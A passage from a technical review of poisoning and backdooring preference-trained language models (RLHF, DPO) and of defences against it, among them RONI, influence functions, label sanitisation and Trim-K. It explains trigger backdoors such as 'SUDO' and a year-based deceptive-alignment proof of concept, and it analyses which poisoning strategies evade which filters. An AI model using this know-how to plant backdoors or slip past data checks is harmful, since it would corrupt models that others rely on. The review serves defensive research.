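Fu and colleagues conclude that model size has a mixed effect. That is true for attacks that insert content, which the larger Llama-2 model resisted much better than the smaller one, while the larger Qwen-1.5 model did much worse than its smaller counterpart. But in attacks that lower quality, the larger model lost more in every family. This may partly reflect the measure, since a better model has more quality to lose. These results give developers no reason to expect a larger model to be more resistant.

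The differences between models on inserted content may be due more to the trigger than to the models. With "What do you think?" as the trigger, the attack raised mentions of Tesla by 6 points in Llama-3 8B and 65 points in Qwen-1.5 14B. With "SUDO", it raised them by 97 and 99 points. People do end messages with "What do you think?", so honest pairs may have contained that trigger and trained the model to ignore it. Honest pairs would hardly ever contain "SUDO".

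Fu and colleagues also varied the poisoning rate, from 0.01% to 5%, and fitted a formula to the share f of answers that mention the target. For Tesla and Llama-3 8B, with r as the poisoning rate, it is:

log f = 143 · r − 7.4

They take this as a sign that even a minimal amount of poison can substantially change a model, but the formula suggests otherwise. With natural logarithms, it gives mentions in 0.06% of answers with no poison, 0.25% at a poisoning rate of 1% and 4.5% at 3%. An exponential curve is nearly flat at the start, so the first few poisoned pairs had very little effect. The formula can't be right at higher rates, because the version for Trump and the same model gives mentions in 189% of answers at a rate of 3%.

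Changing the training method made a modest difference. In a separate test on Llama-2 7B, quality dropped by an average of 30 points with DPO, between 27 and 29 with three alternatives, and 23 with IPO, which Fu and colleagues call the most resilient. But the poisoned IPO model's helpfulness also changed by 21 points when the trigger was absent, compared with 12 for DPO. This spillover into ordinary answers makes the attack easier to notice, but it also weakens the case for calling IPO resilient.

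A planted trigger can also generalize to strings the attacker never used. Fu and colleagues added "Current year: 2024" or "Current year: 2025" to poisoned prompts and did the same with 2022 and 2023 for clean ones. Llama-3 8B's helpfulness score fell from about 63 to 27 for the two poisoned years, and it was almost as low for 2026 and 2027, which had never appeared in training. For 2020 and 2021 it stayed at 63. They call this a proof of concept for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well only while it is in training. That claim seems too strong, because the model only had to learn that later years go with worse answers.

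### Share or absolute number?

Nearly everyone in this field reports the share of poisoned pairs. The same attacks can look quite different as absolute numbers.

| Attack | Training method | Poisoned pairs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baumgärtner and colleagues, HH-RLHF | Best-of-N | 2,000 | 4.6% |
| Baumgärtner and colleagues, Stanford data | Best-of-N | 3,500 | 1% |
| Rando and Tramèr | PPO | About 2,100 | 5% |
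| Pathmanathan and colleagues, random pairs | DPO | About 1,700 to 2,100 | 4% to 5% |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, chosen pairs | DPO | About 210 | 0.5% |
| Sanderson and colleagues | DPO | About 850 | 2% |

The last four rows all come from the same dataset, so they can't show whether the rate or the number of poisoned pairs matters. PoisonBench can't show this either, because raising the rate on a fixed dataset also raises the number. Of these attacks, only Best-of-Venom used datasets of two sizes. The Stanford data has about eight times as many pairs as the HH-RLHF subset, but 1.75 times as many poisoned pairs produced a similar reward model. This suggests that the number matters, but the evidence is weak because the clean reward model on the Stanford data was already halfway to the attacker's goal.

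The best evidence that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data comes from earlier stages of training. Souly and colleagues trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. They planted a trigger that made the models write gibberish. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked at every model size with 250, which made up 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. In supervised fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the number of poisoned examples also mattered far more than the amount of clean data, which ranged from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

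The design of the fine-tuning experiment limits what we can conclude from it about preferences. The researchers always used as many examples of ordinary refusals as poisoned ones, and all the extra clean data consisted of harmless instructions, so the extra data never taught the model to refuse. A developer who collects ten times as many harmlessness preferences also collects ten times as many examples that teach refusal. Those examples don't contain the trigger, so they may not weaken the attack, but nobody seems to have checked. Souly and colleagues did not test preference training, and they remark that earlier work on it had not varied the mix of clean and poisoned data.

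How many poisoned labels an attacker needs probably depends on the goal, as it did in the linear model. A fixed number is probably enough to target a rare trigger or brand, while producing longer answers or generally worse scores probably requires poisoning a share of the data. A fixed number may also be enough to corrupt the reward model but not the language model trained with PPO, because training on clean prompts may gradually remove the planted behaviour. Souly and colleagues found that further clean training slowly weakened their backdoors.

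A dishonest contractor's chances depend on whether a backdoor requires a fixed share of the pairs or a fixed number. If it requires 5% of the pairs, one of 40 contractors with equal shares can't plant it alone, however large the dataset is, because each labels only 2.5%. If it requires about 2,000 pairs, the contractor's share of Anthropic's harmlessness data, roughly 1,060 pairs, would be too small. But in a dataset ten times the size, the same contractor would label more than 10,000 pairs, and could plant the backdoor by poisoning a fifth of them and labeling the rest honestly.

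## Do the spam-filter defences work on preference data?

A developer who fears a dishonest contractor can look for bad pairs before training, or limit how much any one contractor can supply. Between 2008 and 2018, researchers proposed several ways to find bad training mail. Most compare a message with something the filter's owner already trusts, such as clean mail or the labels of similar messages. A developer using preference data has less to trust, because honest annotators often disagree.

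### Testing a message before learning from it

Nelson and colleagues proposed Reject On Negative Impact (RONI) in the same paper as the dictionary attack. It measures the harm that each new message would do:

1. Draw 20 messages from the existing mail for training and 50 for validation.
2. Train one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new message.
3. Count how many more validation messages the second filter gets wrong.
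4. Do this for five separate draws, average the results, and reject the message if the average harm is large.

The test used 120 ordinary spam messages and seven kinds of dictionary attack, with 15 repetitions of each. Training on any attack message reduced the number of ham messages the filter classified correctly by at least 6.8 on average, out of roughly 25 in the validation set. No ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. A threshold between those numbers caught every attack message and rejected none of the ordinary spam.

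The harm from one attack message is visible here because the training set is so small. Suppose half of the 20 messages are ham, and a word occurs in one ham message and no spam. SpamBayes gives the word a score of 0.25. After training on one dictionary message, the score is 0.48, which the filter ignores as neutral. A dictionary word that was not in the training set goes from 0.5 to 0.75. In an inbox of 10,000 messages, one attack message would move most scores far less.

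The small training set also explains why harmless spam could reduce the number of ham messages classified correctly by as many as 4.4. The gap between 4.4 and 6.8 was measured with only 120 ordinary messages, and a busy mail server would probably receive some whose effect falls inside it. Nelson and colleagues call the experiments preliminary. They didn't test ham messages as candidates for training, so the results don't show how much legitimate mail RONI would reject.

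RONI could not tell focused attacks from ordinary spam because a focused attack raises the spam scores of words in one future email, and the validation messages contain few of those words. An owner who had a similar email, such as last year's bid from the same company, could add it to the validation set, but would have to guess which email the attacker wanted to block.

### A backdoor should pass the same test

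A triggered backdoor resembles a focused attack in this respect, because it changes the model's behaviour only on prompts missing from the validation set. In the simple model of Rando and Tramèr's attack, the reward model has one weight for harmlessness and another that applies only when the trigger is present. If nothing penalises large weights, the honest pairs alone determine the first weight. Removing one of many poisoned pairs then changes only the second weight, so the number of errors on ordinary validation pairs stays the same.

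With RONI's small samples, a poisoned pair might have a slight effect. For example, training on 20 ordinary pairs, 16 of them labelled in favour of the harmless answer, with a penalty of half the squared weights, gives harmlessness a weight of 1.08. Adding one triggered pair with a false label lowers the weight to 0.96, and adding one ordinary pair with a false label instead lowers it to 0.93. In both cases the model still ranks the harmless answer higher in every comparison, so RONI would count no new errors. Even on a more sensitive measure, the poisoned pair would look like a routine annotation mistake.

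Nobody appears to have run RONI pair by pair against a preference backdoor. The closest experiment is in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, which considers a developer who adopts a whole dataset if it improves a benchmark score. With 10% of the pairs poisoned, two models trained with DPO produced the attacker's content more often on new prompts. Both still improved on the benchmark, so the developer would have accepted the data.

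RONI is also too slow for preference data. Testing each of Anthropic's 42,500 harmlessness pairs with five draws would take more than 200,000 extra training runs, which is easy for a program that counts words but not for a language model. Training a large model on 20 pairs would also show little about what it learns from thousands.

Influence functions avoid the retraining. They estimate how the validation loss would change if one training pair counted slightly more:

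influence of pair i = −(gradient of validation loss) · H⁻¹ · (gradient of pair i's loss)

This is nearly the same formula that the gradient-based attack uses, and H is again the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. A positive value means the pair makes the model worse on the validation data.

In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025), Min, Lee and colleagues made this practical for a reward model based on Llama-3-8B by approximating H⁻¹ and compressing each pair's gradient from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. Compressing the gradients of 100,000 pairs took 11.1 hours, and the influence calculation then took about a minute and a half.

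One study tested influence functions on 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness data. In one experiment it flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer answers, and in another it flipped 4.17% to favour sycophantic ones. It measured success by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen flipped pair looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen unflipped one, so guessing scores 0.5. Influence functions reached 0.80 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy, compared with about 0.6 for methods based on distance or on the reward model's uncertainty. Influence functions also did better than asking GPT-4o which answer was more helpful.

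An AUC of 0.80 still means many false alarms when few labels are bad. If the influence scores of flipped and unflipped pairs followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught 80% of the 984 length flips would also flag about 5,100 unflipped pairs. A developer could reasonably discard the flagged pairs or have someone check them, but could not treat a flag as proof that the labeller was dishonest.

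Min and colleagues found something similar in Anthropic's original labels. People reviewed the 100 pairs that the method ranked as most harmful and judged 47 labels wrong, 38 right and 15 too close to call. In a random sample of 100, they judged 13 labels wrong.

The method depends on choosing the right validation data. To find the length bias, the researchers used 2,629 pairs in which the preferred answer was both helpful and short. A general validation set worked less well, and one from a different dataset gave an AUC of only 0.62. As few as 50 suitable pairs were enough, which is encouraging for a developer who knows what bias to look for.

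Min and colleagues did not test triggers. In the two-weight model, a triggered pair has exactly zero influence on the loss for ordinary pairs, so no amount of ordinary validation data would expose it. The developer would need validation prompts that contain the trigger, but a developer who knew the trigger could search the dataset for it.

### Moving the thresholds

The other defence that Nelson and colleagues proposed leaves the attack mail in the training set and changes how the filter reads its own scores. A dictionary attack raises the scores of ham, but it also raises those of spam, so spam may still score higher than ham. The owner trains a filter on half the mail, uses it to score the other half, and calculates this share for each possible threshold t:

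g(t) = spam below t / (spam below t + ham above t)

The share, g, rises from 0 to 1 as t increases. The filter labels a message ham if it scores below the value of t where g is 0.05, and spam if it scores above the value where g is 0.95. A second version uses 0.10 and 0.90.

After a dictionary attack, the filter with these dynamic thresholds never classified ham as spam and marked only a moderate amount of it unsure. But it marked almost all spam unsure, even when the attack made up just 1% of the inbox. The owner would no longer lose legitimate mail but would have to sort the spam by hand.

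A reward model has no such thresholds. Only the differences between its scores matter, so an attack that raised every score equally would do no harm.

The nearest equivalent is probably rescaling, since random flips shrink the gaps between scores. A developer who knew the flip rate could multiply the scores to restore typical gaps, or weaken PPO's penalty by the same factor, which has the same effect. Neither would help once poisoning has made a harmful answer score higher than a refusal, because multiplying both scores by a positive number doesn't change their order.

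### Do similar pairs have similar labels?

Label sanitisation tries to correct bad labels. Paudice and colleagues expect the most damaging flips to fall on easy cases, where a false label is surrounded by genuine labels of the opposite kind. Their method finds the most common label among the k nearest neighbours of each training example. If the share of neighbours with that label reaches a threshold between 50% and 100%, the method gives the example that label.

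The researchers tested label sanitisation against their own attack, with 20% of labels flipped. On the Spambase emails, sanitisation brought the classifier's error close to its level before the attack. It worked as well on breast cancer data and only slightly worse on handwritten digits. When there was no attack, sanitisation made the classifier a little less accurate because it changed some genuine labels.

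The tests used only 100 training examples each, and they favoured the defender. The researchers chose k using 100 validation examples that the attacker could not change, and the attacker did not try to avoid detection, for example by flipping the labels of less obvious cases. Larger values of k worked better against heavy poisoning and smaller values against light poisoning, so the defender needs some idea of how heavy the poisoning is.

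The method can be adapted to preference data by comparing pairs of answers on the difference between their features. In a linear reward model, two pairs with nearly the same feature difference have nearly the same chance of each outcome, but their labels can still differ. If 75% of honest annotators would choose one kind of answer, 25% of the labels on such pairs will mark the other kind as better, even with no mistakes or attacks.

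Replacing each of those labels with the majority label of nine neighbours would turn a 75% preference into one of about 95%, if the labels are independent. The score gap that fits the data would grow from 1.10 to almost 3. Sanitisation would remove many false labels, but it would also erase most evidence that some people disagree. Where opinion was split 60 to 40, the majority of nine would favour the less popular answer about 27% of the time. For mail whose labels are 95% correct, the majority of nine would be wrong about three times in 100,000.

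An attacker may also control the neighbours that sanitisation relies on. Wu and colleagues' rank-by-distance attack flips the labels on the answers most similar to its target, so the nearest neighbours of one flipped pair are likely to be other flipped pairs. Sanitisation would then leave the false labels in place and might flip a few correct ones to match.

Sanitisation might work better against a backdoor. If the similarity measure ignored the prompts and compared only the answers, a triggered pair would mostly have correctly labelled neighbours, and their labels would be used to correct it. If the measure included the prompts, triggered pairs might cluster together, and their poisoned labels would then agree and go uncorrected. Nobody seems to have tested this. The nearest-neighbour method that Min and colleagues compared with influence functions measured distance from the validation pairs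 and did not use neighbours' labels, so its poor result is weak evidence about sanitisation.

### Does the poison form a cluster?

Miller, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks*, look for attack emails in groups rather than one message at a time. They point out that RONI needs clean validation data and assumes that the first version of the filter was clean. If the original training set already contained attack emails, the filter's owner has nothing reliable to compare new mail with.

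Their defence is for naive Bayes filters, which describe all spam with one set of word frequencies. Attack messages labelled as spam but full of ham words distort those frequencies. The defence allows spam to have two sets instead:

P(message | spam) = β₁ · P₁(message) + β₂ · P₂(message)

P₁ and P₂ each have their own word frequencies, and β₁ and β₂ are the shares of spam that each describes. The algorithm starts P₂ with the word frequencies of ham, so that its group collects messages that look like ham. It then alternates between assigning messages to the two groups and updating each group's word frequencies. It uses a statistical test that penalises extra complexity to check whether two groups fit the mail better than one. The owner discards the group whose messages mostly look like ham.

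The researchers trained the filter on 8,000 ham and 7,977 spam messages from the TREC 2005 collection. They made attack messages about as long as ordinary spam, drawing words at random according to how often they occur in ham. When the attack arrived during retraining, the filter with two groups stayed about 90% accurate, even with 100,000 attack messages. In one version of the attack, at most one attack message ended up among the genuine spam. The defence also did far better than the ordinary filter when a large attack was present from the start.

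These attacks were much larger than those on SpamBayes. The ordinary filter's accuracy began to fall quickly only after about 20,000 attack messages, two and a half times the number of genuine spam messages. A hundred very long dictionary messages would be a different test, though they might be even easier to separate.

Poisoned preference examples sometimes form an obvious group, such as Rando and Tramèr's prompts ending in "SUDO". An attacker can make the group less obvious by using an ordinary sentence as the trigger, or a family of phrases, as in *GREAT*.

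Baumgärtner and colleagues argue that detection doesn't work against their attack, which makes a model praise or criticise a chosen entity, because the poisoned answers closely resemble the originals in wording and meaning. This may be too pessimistic, since all 2,000 pairs they added to the HH-RLHF data mention the target in at least one answer. If more than 4% of a general dataset mentioned Coca-Cola, a simple count of names would probably reveal it. The same number of mentions of refugees might stand out less, and an attacker who wanted a subtler effect could add fewer pairs.

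Pure label flips are harder to find this way, because the poisoned pairs differ from the rest only in how their labels relate to their content. In the attack that favours longer answers, for instance, the flipped pairs look like honestly labelled pairs in which the annotator preferred the longer answer.

### What happened when researchers tested filters on preferences?

Wu and colleagues tested several existing defences against their attacks, which promote or demote a chosen outcome. The spectral outlier defence puts the winner first in every pair, finds the directions in which the data vary most, and removes pairs that are extreme in those directions. Another defence removes the pairs with the largest loss and retrains the model. A third, ALIBI, randomises the labels to limit the influence of any single label, then uses Bayesian statistics to reduce the damage from the added noise.

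| Data | Spectral outliers | Largest losses | ALIBI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model safety, 0.3% flipped | No significant effect | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Simulated robots | Little effect in most cases | Little effect in most cases | Helped for Hopper and Walker, but not Reacher |
| Atari games | Generally ineffective | Limited effect | Limited effect, but the most consistent |
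| Amazon reviews, 10% flipped | Not very effective | Not very effective | Success fell from 100% to about 60% for promotion and 40% for demotion |

The researchers left a further method, Meta-Sift, out of the language model test because it requires too much repeated training.

The loss-based defence failed even though it was given the number of labels the attacker could flip, which real developers wouldn't know. It removed one and a half times that many pairs, or about 135 of 30,000 for the language model. If just 10% of honest labels disagreed with the reward model, the candidates for removal would have included 3,000 honest pairs as well as the 90 flipped ones. A successful attack also makes the model agree with the flipped labels, which lowers their loss. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* instead removes pairs based on their impact on training.

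ALIBI may have failed on the language model because the dataset contains many identical answers. Limiting the influence of each label helps less when 90 false labels all concern nearly the same answer.

Results are better for random errors. *Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) trains two reward models side by side and uses each to filter the other's data. With 40% of the labels wrong, this improved the score on RewardBench by up to 9.94 points. Two models trained on data with random errors tend to make different mistakes, so each can filter out some of the errors the other would miss. A targeted attack would push both models in the same direction, and they might then fail to filter out the poisoned pairs.

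A filter can also use the reward model's internal features. SAFER, by Shi and colleagues, ranks pairs by these features, and the ranking can be used to attack a dataset or to clean it by dropping the pairs with the lowest scores. The table shows the reward models' safety scores on RewardBench after part of a dataset of about 102,000 pairs was removed.

| Pairs removed | 1B model, random | 1B model, SAFER | 3B model, random | 3B model, SAFER |
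|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3% | 92.3% | 94.9% | 94.9% |
| 2% | 92.6% | 93.1% | 94.6% | 95.4% |
| 4% | 93.0% | 94.2% | 94.3% | 96.5% |
| 10% | 91.2% | 93.4% | 94.1% | 95.8% |

The gains were small, and removing more than 4% of the pairs did not increase them, probably because the filter had begun to discard useful pairs. Shi and colleagues tested SAFER on the original data, without planted poison, so the results show that it can find some unhelpful pairs but not that it can stop an attack.

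The filter might catch their own attack, which flips the highest-ranked pairs. Swapping the two answers reverses the sign of a pair's score, so the same method would then rank the flipped pairs as the worst. This assumes the developer can still identify the safety features after training on poisoned data. Without the filter, flipping 0.5% of the labels this way lowered the smaller model's safety score from 92.3% to 83.1%, while the same number of random flips did no damage.

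Shi and colleagues also cite COBRA, a 2025 framework by Haider and colleagues that bases rewards on consensus to limit malicious feedback. Consensus can help when only a minority of the sources are poisoned. If an attacker has spread a few hundred triggered pairs across all the sources, they may agree on the wrong answer.

### Controls on who supplies the data

Developers who can't detect poisoned data can still make it harder to insert. Of the controls researchers have suggested, using separate data sources for different stages of training has the best experimental support. Baumgärtner and colleagues recommend it because their reward model, trained on clean data, mostly did not select poisoned answers until these became common. The PPO experiments by Sanderson and colleagues also support it, because poisoning only one of the two stages left almost no backdoor.

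Separate data sources help less with DPO, where poisoned preferences alone were enough for the attack to work. The protection may also be weak if the clean reward model scores the poisoned text highly, as it did on the Stanford data. Using a smaller reward model does not prevent the attack, since Baumgärtner and colleagues found that one with 770 million parameters was also vulnerable.

Developers don't need preference labels for tasks that a program can check. Sanderson and colleagues point to group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to each prompt and a fixed rule scores them. They cite work by Blagoev and colleagues showing that an attacker can still poison GRPO when untrusted computers generate the answers.

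Developers can also estimate how reliable each annotator is. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) estimates annotator reliability and the most likely true labels together, and gives more weight to labels on which annotators agree. It reports better results than other methods on alignment benchmarks. However, the method is designed for inconsistent feedback, so it may not catch an attacker who labels consistently.

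An annotator who lies only occasionally would be hard to spot. If honest annotators agree about 73% of the time, as OpenAI's did, someone who reversed 5% of their labels would still agree with colleagues about 70% of the time. The developer would need second opinions on roughly 1,500 of that person's pairs to distinguish the two rates with reasonable confidence. Separate reliability scores for each topic would expose an annotator who is honest about everything except one company, but each score would be based on fewer pairs.

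Wu and colleagues propose two other controls but tested neither. One is to split the work among many annotators. They note that 70 people labelled a dataset of about 330,000 question-answer pairs, so four dishonest ones could have poisoned nearly 6% of it. To keep every annotator's share below the 0.3% that sufficed for the attack on the language model, the developer would need at least 334 people. Even then, the attacker could open several accounts, as the spammers who reported mail to Gmail did.

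Their other proposal is to collect several labels for each pair and take the majority. Suppose honest annotators independently choose the better answer 84% of the time. A dishonest annotator who supplies the only label always gets the wrong answer into the data. With two honest colleagues, the wrong answer wins 29% of the time, and with four it wins 12% of the time. On pairs where honest opinion is evenly split, a dishonest annotator with two honest colleagues still gets the label they want 75% of the time. The developer pays three or five times as much for each pair. Taking the majority also hides real disagreement, as sanitisation does, but keeping all the labels would avoid this.

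Having different people write the prompts and rank the answers would make Rando and Tramèr's attack much harder, although nobody appears to have tested this. If one of 40 annotators wrote 1,060 prompts with a trigger and the developer distributed them at random for ranking, that annotator would rank only about 27 of them. Honest annotators would rank the rest, and their labels would teach the reward model to ignore the trigger. If honest annotators choose the harmless answer 80% of the time and attackers always choose the harmful one, at least 16 of the 40 would have to collude for harmful answers to win most of the triggered pairs.

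This separation does not stop attacks that only need false labels, such as those that promote an existing answer or favour longer ones. Checks on annotators also cannot protect the data after labelling is finished. A customer of the malicious training platform that Entezami and Naseh describe could check every annotator and still receive a poisoned model.

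## Can training tolerate flips that nobody detects?

A developer who cannot find the false labels can still train in a way that limits the effect of a small number of them. Researchers have proved such guarantees for simple models, including a simplified form of DPO. The proofs rest on assumptions that a real attack may not meet, and in some experiments the newest method did worse than no defence.

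### A limit on every learner

In the 1980s, the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a model of learning with malicious errors, which Michael Kearns and Ming Li then analysed. Each training example has a probability η of coming from an attacker, who can choose both its content and its label. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* gives the resulting limit. No method can guarantee an error rate of ε, however many examples it has, once

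η ≥ ε / (1 + ε)

Suppose, for example, that a spam filter trains on 1,000 honest messages, and 100 of them are copies of a newsletter that could be either spam or ham. An attacker adds another 100 copies with the opposite label, which make up 9.1% of the enlarged training set. The newsletter now has equal numbers of each label, so the filter cannot determine which are honest. If it picks the wrong label, it misclassifies 10% of honest mail. An attacker who could flip labels would need to flip only 50 of the original 100 to create the same tie.

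Random errors are easier to tolerate than adversarial ones. *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025) contrasts adversarial noise with benign noise, in which every label has the same independent chance of flipping. Researchers can modify many efficient learning algorithms to cope with benign noise at rates below 50%.

A limit on the overall error rate also gives little protection against backdoors. A model that is wrong on 1% of prompts meets a 1% guarantee even if that 1% includes every prompt with the attacker's trigger.

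### A certificate for each prediction

Rosenfeld, Winston and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Robustness to Label-Flipping Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, offer a guarantee for individual predictions. Imagine training a classifier many times, each time flipping every label independently with probability q, and taking a majority vote of the results. A few extra flips by an attacker hardly change this random mixture of training sets, so they cannot overturn a lopsided vote. If the winning class gets a share p of the vote, the prediction is safe against r flips as long as

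r ≤ log(4p(1 − p)) / ( 2(1 − 2q) · log(q / (1 − q)) )

With q at 40%, a 99% majority is safe against 19 flips and a 90% majority against 6. Raising q to 45% increases those numbers to 80 and 25, but noisier labels make large majorities harder to get.

Thousands of training runs would be slow, so Rosenfeld and colleagues use a linear classifier, for which they can calculate a bound on the vote directly. On photographs of dogs and fish, 81.3% of predictions were both correct and certified against an attack that could have reduced an undefended classifier's accuracy to below 1%. The method lowers ordinary accuracy somewhat. It distinguished handwritten ones from sevens 94.5% of the time, compared with 99.1% for an undefended classifier.

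This kind of certificate is useful against an attack on one chosen email, because it applies to each prediction separately. But it covers only flipped labels, so it would not help against the dictionary attack on SpamBayes.

### Correcting for a known flip rate

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that every preference label has the same independent chance ε of being wrong and that the developer knows ε. For each pair, let L be the DPO loss with the label as recorded and L′ the loss with the two answers swapped. Their corrected loss is

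corrected loss = ( (1 − ε) · L − ε · L′ ) / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose ε is 20% and the model favours the truly better answer by two points. The ordinary loss is 0.13 if the label is right and 2.13 if it is wrong. The corrected loss is −0.54 if the label is right and 2.79 if it is wrong. Since the label has an 80% chance of being right and a 20% chance of being wrong, the corrected loss averages 0.13, the same as the ordinary loss with a clean label.

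An older method, conservative DPO, adds the swapped loss instead of subtracting it. This makes the model less confident, but the average loss no longer equals the clean loss.

Chowdhury and colleagues tested both on a version of GPT-2 that learned to write positive film reviews. They flipped 40% of the labels and gave the corrected method the true rate as an input. The table shows the average score for positive sentiment.

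| Method | Clean labels, ordinary loss | Flipped labels, ordinary loss | Flipped labels, conservative loss | Flipped labels, corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| PPO | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

The test suited the method because the flips were random and the researchers had kept only pairs with a clear difference in sentiment. In practice, a developer has to estimate the flip rate, and Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing it by cross-validation.

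When an attacker chooses which labels to flip, the assumption that every label is equally likely to be wrong fails. Suppose honest annotators prefer the harmless answer 80% of the time on a topic that makes up 10% of the dataset. If an attacker reverses every label on that topic, the recorded preference for the harmless answer drops to 20%. The corrected loss, with ε set to 10%, adjusts for random errors, which pull preferences toward 50%. It therefore moves the preference further from 50%, to 12.5%.

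The correction also amplifies the effect of each flip. In log-linear DPO, a flip shifts the gradient by a constant vector, and the corrected loss divides that vector by 1 − 2ε. When ε is 30%, each flip shifts the gradient 2.5 times as much. The correction also amplifies honest labels, so the amplification does no harm on average when the flips are random, but it fully amplifies the combined effect when an attacker chooses flips that reinforce one another.

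### Keeping the pairs that fit best

Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, allow for a much stronger attacker, who sees the whole dataset and can alter a share ε of the pairs in any way, including the answers. Their method learns the reward model by trimmed maximum likelihood:

1. Start with an initial reward model.
2. Keep the share 1 − ε of pairs whose labels the model finds most probable.
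3. Retrain on those pairs.
4. Repeat until the fit hardly improves.

When the data provide little information about some features, the method also uses other reward models that fit the data almost as well, and searches for behaviour that earns a good reward even under the least favourable of them.

The guarantee limits how much reward the trained model loses compared with the best possible one. If the data vary enough in every feature, this limit grows almost in proportion to ε, the corrupted share of the data. Under weaker conditions, it grows with the square root or the fourth root of ε. With the fourth root, cutting the corrupted share from 16% to 1% may only halve the limit.

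These results assume that rewards are linear in known features and that the developer knows an upper limit on ε. Mandal and colleagues ran only preliminary simulations in a grid world, and they describe a test on language models as interesting but challenging.

Trimmed likelihood resembles the loss-based defence that failed against Wu and colleagues' attack, and it can fail in the same way if the attack makes the model predict the false labels. Mandal and colleagues' strongest guarantee avoids this problem by requiring enough variation in every feature, with more required as ε rises. A trigger that appears in no honest pair would not meet that requirement.

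### Dropping the pairs that could do the most harm

*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* comes from the three researchers who had earlier shown how to choose flips that add up to a target. It uses the same mathematics for defence. Each pair gets a score equal to the length of the gradient shift that a flip would cause:

s = β · ‖d‖

Here d is the difference between the two answers' features. Flipping a label swaps the answers, which reverses d but doesn't change its length, so an attacker who can only flip labels cannot change the scores. The developer can calculate the scores before training and doesn't need clean validation data, as RONI does.

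Given an upper limit K on the number of flips, Trim-K Robust-DPO drops the K pairs with the highest scores and trains on the rest. It does not identify which labels are false, so it usually discards unflipped pairs as well.

The trained model can therefore differ from one trained on clean data for two reasons. Dropping pairs changes the gradient even when every label is honest, which is the defence's own bias. And some flips may survive among the pairs that remain. With N pairs in total, and δ as the highest score left after trimming, the paper proves that

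defence bias ≤ ( K · δ + sum of the K dropped scores ) / N

effect of surviving flips ≤ K · δ / (N − K)

Suppose five pairs have scores of 1.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, and K is 1. The pairs differ in a single feature, and every honest label favours the answer with more of it. At the start of training the model gives each answer a 50% chance, so each pair contributes half its score to the gradient. These contributions average 0.35 across all five pairs and 0.21 without the first. The table shows how far the gradient is from its clean value.

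| Label the attacker flips | Ordinary DPO | Trim-K with K = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.14 |
| The pair scoring 1.8 | 0.36 | 0.14 |
| The pair scoring 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.29 |

Trimming helps if the attacker flips the pair with the highest score. If the attacker flips the pair with the second-highest score instead, trimming removes an honest pair and leaves the flipped one in the training data, so ordinary DPO would have done better.

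The proven bounds are looser than these figures. They allow a defence bias of 0.48 and a surviving effect of 0.15, for a total of 0.63, although the worst flip moves the ordinary DPO gradient by only 0.36. In general, the total is never less than the most that K flips could move the ordinary DPO gradient, because that amount is the sum of the dropped scores divided by N, which the bound on the defence bias always includes. The guarantee therefore never shows that trimming is safer than leaving the data alone, and the paper says that its bounds do not rank the methods.

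The researchers bound the change in the finished model by dividing the gradient error by the curvature m, as in their attack paper. This works only if training stays within a bounded region around the starting model. If m is small, the bound is weak, so they also try a penalty on distance from the starting weights. The penalty increases the curvature, but it introduces another bias because it keeps the model closer to its starting weights even when the labels are honest.

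Soft-Trim-K keeps all the pairs and gives less weight to the K highest-scoring ones. The pair ranked j gets the weight

weight = e^( −(K + 1 − j) / τ )

Using a very small τ amounts to dropping the pairs, and using a very large τ amounts to ordinary DPO. In the main experiment, K was 48,000 and τ was 20,000, so the highest-scoring pair had a weight of about 0.09 and the 48,000th had a weight of almost 1.

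### Where trimming lost

The main experiment used 160,000 pairs from the Stanford Human Preferences data and a log-linear model built on fixed features from a small text encoder. The researchers flipped 30% of the labels in three ways: at random, starting with the highest scores, and with their own targeted attack. They measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a model trained on clean labels, over 100 possible answers to each prompt. A lower divergence means the flips changed the model less, but its answers aren't necessarily better. The table includes the corrected loss of Chowdhury and colleagues, along with WDPO and KLDPO, two methods designed for training data that differ from the conditions of use.

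| Method | No attack | Random flips | Highest-scoring pairs flipped | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 0 | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| DPO with penalty | 0.069 | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trim-K | 0 | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Soft-Trim-K | 0 | 0.037 | 0.064 | 0.320 |
| Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Soft-Trim-K with penalty | 0.069 | 0.089 | 0.093 | 0.123 |
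| Corrected loss | 0 | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |
| WDPO | 0.096 | 0.098 | 0.101 | 0.103 |
| KLDPO | 0.089 | 0.096 | 0.102 | 0.107 |

The defender knew the exact number of flips and set K to zero when there was no attack. A defender who wrongly expected 48,000 flips in clean data would have caused a divergence of 0.018 with Trim-K and 0.007 with the soft version.

Trim-K did best when the attacker flipped the highest-scoring pairs, which are the pairs it drops. Against the targeted attack, trimming alone did worse than ordinary DPO. Only 42% of the flipped pairs were among the 48,000 highest-scoring pairs, so false labels still made up about 25% of the data after trimming, and trimming had also removed many influential unflipped pairs.

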